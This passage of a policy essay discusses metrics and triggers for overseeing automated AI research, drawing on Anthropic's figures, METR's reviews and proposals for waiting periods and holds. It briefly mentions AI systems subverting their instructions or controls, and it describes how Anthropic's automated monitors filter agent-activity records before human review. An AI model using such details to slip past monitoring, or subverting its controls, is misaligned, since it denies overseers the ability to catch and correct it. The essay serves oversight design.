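*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight. Companies could fairly easily start by tracking how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and how much of their research budget goes to capital, such as computing, instead of people. They could also keep lists of what AI systems have permission to do. Running experiments that compare people with and without AI would take more work, as would reviewing old decisions to count the mistakes that reviewers missed.

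Some of these metrics, unlike the index or the share, help track what Chan and colleagues call the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap, for example by giving researchers more time to check work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together. If a company lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work, that should cause more concern than either change alone.

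Anthropic's published figures show why a trigger needs more than one measure. Two of the figures in the table come from its investor filing, as cited in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

| Measure | Change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Value of internal Claude use at customer prices | More than 250 times, January to September 2026 | Whether the extra use achieved anything |
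| Code contributed per engineer each day | More than 45 times the 2024 average, July to September 2026 | Whether the company needed the code |
| Share of research that Claude leads | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | The time people spend supervising |
| Pace of progress in tests | 1.9 times the earlier pace, since October 2025 | Skills that are hard to test |

A 250-fold increase is almost eight doublings, about one a month. A rule requiring an assessment at every doubling of internal use would have kept reviewers constantly busy, even though the pace of progress had not clearly doubled once. Usage figures would still be a reasonable signal to look more closely at everything else, because they are available early and companies already collect them for billing or planning.

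How a company prices its AI use also affects when it crosses the threshold. Anthropic reports that the value of its internal Claude use first exceeded monthly staff costs in April 2026. It valued Claude at what customers would pay and excluded share-based pay from staff costs, and both choices probably made the date earlier. A company could use different accounting methods to shift the date by months without changing how it works. Chan and colleagues' capital share would have the same problem unless a rule specified the accounting method.

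OpenAI has proposed another measure, the perplexity of its models after pretraining, which thezvi's *AI #196* mentions as a possible way to pace the industry. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A value of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is less likely than a test score to reach its best possible value, and a company can measure it cheaply. But companies would have to use the same text and divide it the same way. Perplexity after pretraining also leaves out later training, tools and the number of agents, so it could replace the index in the illustrative rule but not the other two quantities.

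### Routine alarms, shaded figures and rival companies

If assessments come too often, people may stop taking them seriously. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. If every new record required a full assessment, the assessments would soon become routine. The 5-point trigger was met about every five months, which is close to how often Anthropic already publishes its risk reports.

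That interval will shrink if progress accelerates. At the average rate from o1 to Astra, models gain 5 points in a little over four months. At twice that rate, the same gain would take about nine weeks. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment of Anthropic, so reviewers would have to begin the next assessment before finishing the last.

Employing more reviewers and varying the depth of their work would be better than raising the trigger to 10 points, which would be easiest but would loosen the rule just as research was speeding up. A short check could follow each trigger, with a deep assessment at least once a year or whenever the index and the share both exceed their limits. Bot Mutiny says METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which over eleven weeks comes to about 27 weeks of one person's time. Even five such assessments a year would cost little for a company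 of Anthropic's size. The main constraint is the shortage of qualified reviewers who are independent enough to be credible.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows how heavily a company can filter routine alarms. According to Mint, automated systems mark roughly 100,000 records of agent activity for further checks each week and pass about 50 of them to people. This may be a sensible way to handle so many records, but its value depends on how well the automated checks in between catch real problems. An evaluator could test those checks by planting known problems among the 100,000 records and counting how many reach a person.

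Companies could also understate their figures. METR's complaint about the August report suggests that even a detailed public account can give too low an impression, and the figure for the share of research that Claude leads is based on Claude's own ratings. Neither proves bad faith, but if a 10-point rise triggers an outside review and the company decides how to classify tasks between AL3 and AL4, small judgements can add up in its favour.

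A company that wants to avoid a hold has reason to make its progress sound slow, but it may also want to sound fast to raise money. In its filing, Anthropic told investors that the computing power it devotes to internal use was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". A rule could make it harder to give investors and reviewers different impressions by requiring the same figures, with the same definitions, in documents for both.

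The evaluator should calculate the totals from raw records, and human graders from outside the company should grade a sample of tasks. The evaluator could publish each total, its margin of error and the method while keeping the technical causes secret. Anthropic similarly let METR share its main conclusions freely, though it feared that METR's evidence would help other developers. METR also published its original review of the February report alongside an updated one so readers could see what had changed, which is good practice for any record that companies may later revise.

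A count for one company still leaves out rivals' progress. Suppose reviewers assess a company at 160 points, and a rival then reaches 166. The first company's total has not changed, but society has less time to prepare. If the purpose is to protect that time, the count should use the companies' combined records. A public body could apply the 5-point trigger to the best model at any company, released or not, and call a joint review of the leading developers when the trigger is met.

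Such a body would need confidential reports. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. Their candidates for reporting include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, cases in which AI systems subverted their instructions or controls, and how computing power is divided. A regulator could not tell from an industry total which company should act, so the body would need each company's figures even if it published only the total.

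### An assessment, a review or a halt

A fresh full assessment is the least burdensome consequence, and a false alarm wastes only some staff time. But the company judges itself and then uses the result as the new reference. If the assessment in the February report had moved the reference, for example, the next comparison would have started from a conclusion that METR thought the evidence did not support. The reference in the illustrative rule therefore moves only after an outside reviewer has accepted the assessment.

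Outside review takes more work but can change the result. In February METR found faults that Anthropic had missed, though it did not overturn the company's conclusion, and in November it estimated a larger acceleration than the system cards had. Reviewers still depend on access, and they may disagree with the company. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold. A few days later, in the system card that Zinner quotes, Anthropic still placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below it, though without much certainty. A review alone cannot settle whether research should continue at the same pace when the evidence allows such different readings.

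A hold actually limits the total, but it also does the most damage if imposed by mistake. Regulators would have to decide how certain they need to be before imposing one. METR's central estimate of 1.9 would not trigger a hold at 2. But the 95% interval extends to 2.8, so the estimate would trigger a hold if the standard were only that reviewers cannot rule out a doubling. With the same relative uncertainty, so would a central estimate of about 1.4. The standard of proof could vary by consequence, with outside review beginning when reviewers cannot rule out a doubling and a hold beginning when they think a doubling is more likely than not.

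In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period, a measure between a review and a halt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

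A waiting period can slow the feedback between one model and the next. Suppose again that each new model makes research 15% faster and takes three months to build, so that five models double the pace in 15 months. If the full wait is added to each cycle, a 14-day wait would extend the doubling time to about 17 months, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would extend it to between 25 and 30 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers would continue working with the older model during the wait. The pace would still double eventually, so a waiting period works better alongside a ceiling than in place of one.

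Critics doubt that officials should have such power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who would control it. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. These concerns apply much more to an open-ended halt than to an assessment. Published numbers, a fixed length and a right of appeal would limit an official's discretion, and a rule that covered only companies above a certain size would spare small developers. But large companies would still have the most influence over the definitions.

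Competition also makes a halt at one company less effective. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A halt at one company may give the lead to another, possibly one that keeps worse records. A company might also hide an increase to avoid falling behind.

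The illustrative rule therefore uses a 60-day hold only at the ceiling. By then the company should have had several assessments and time to prepare its safeguards. If the evaluator finds the safeguards ready, the hold ends after 60 days. If not, a public authority would have to decide whether to extend the hold, give its reasons and say what the company must do to end it.
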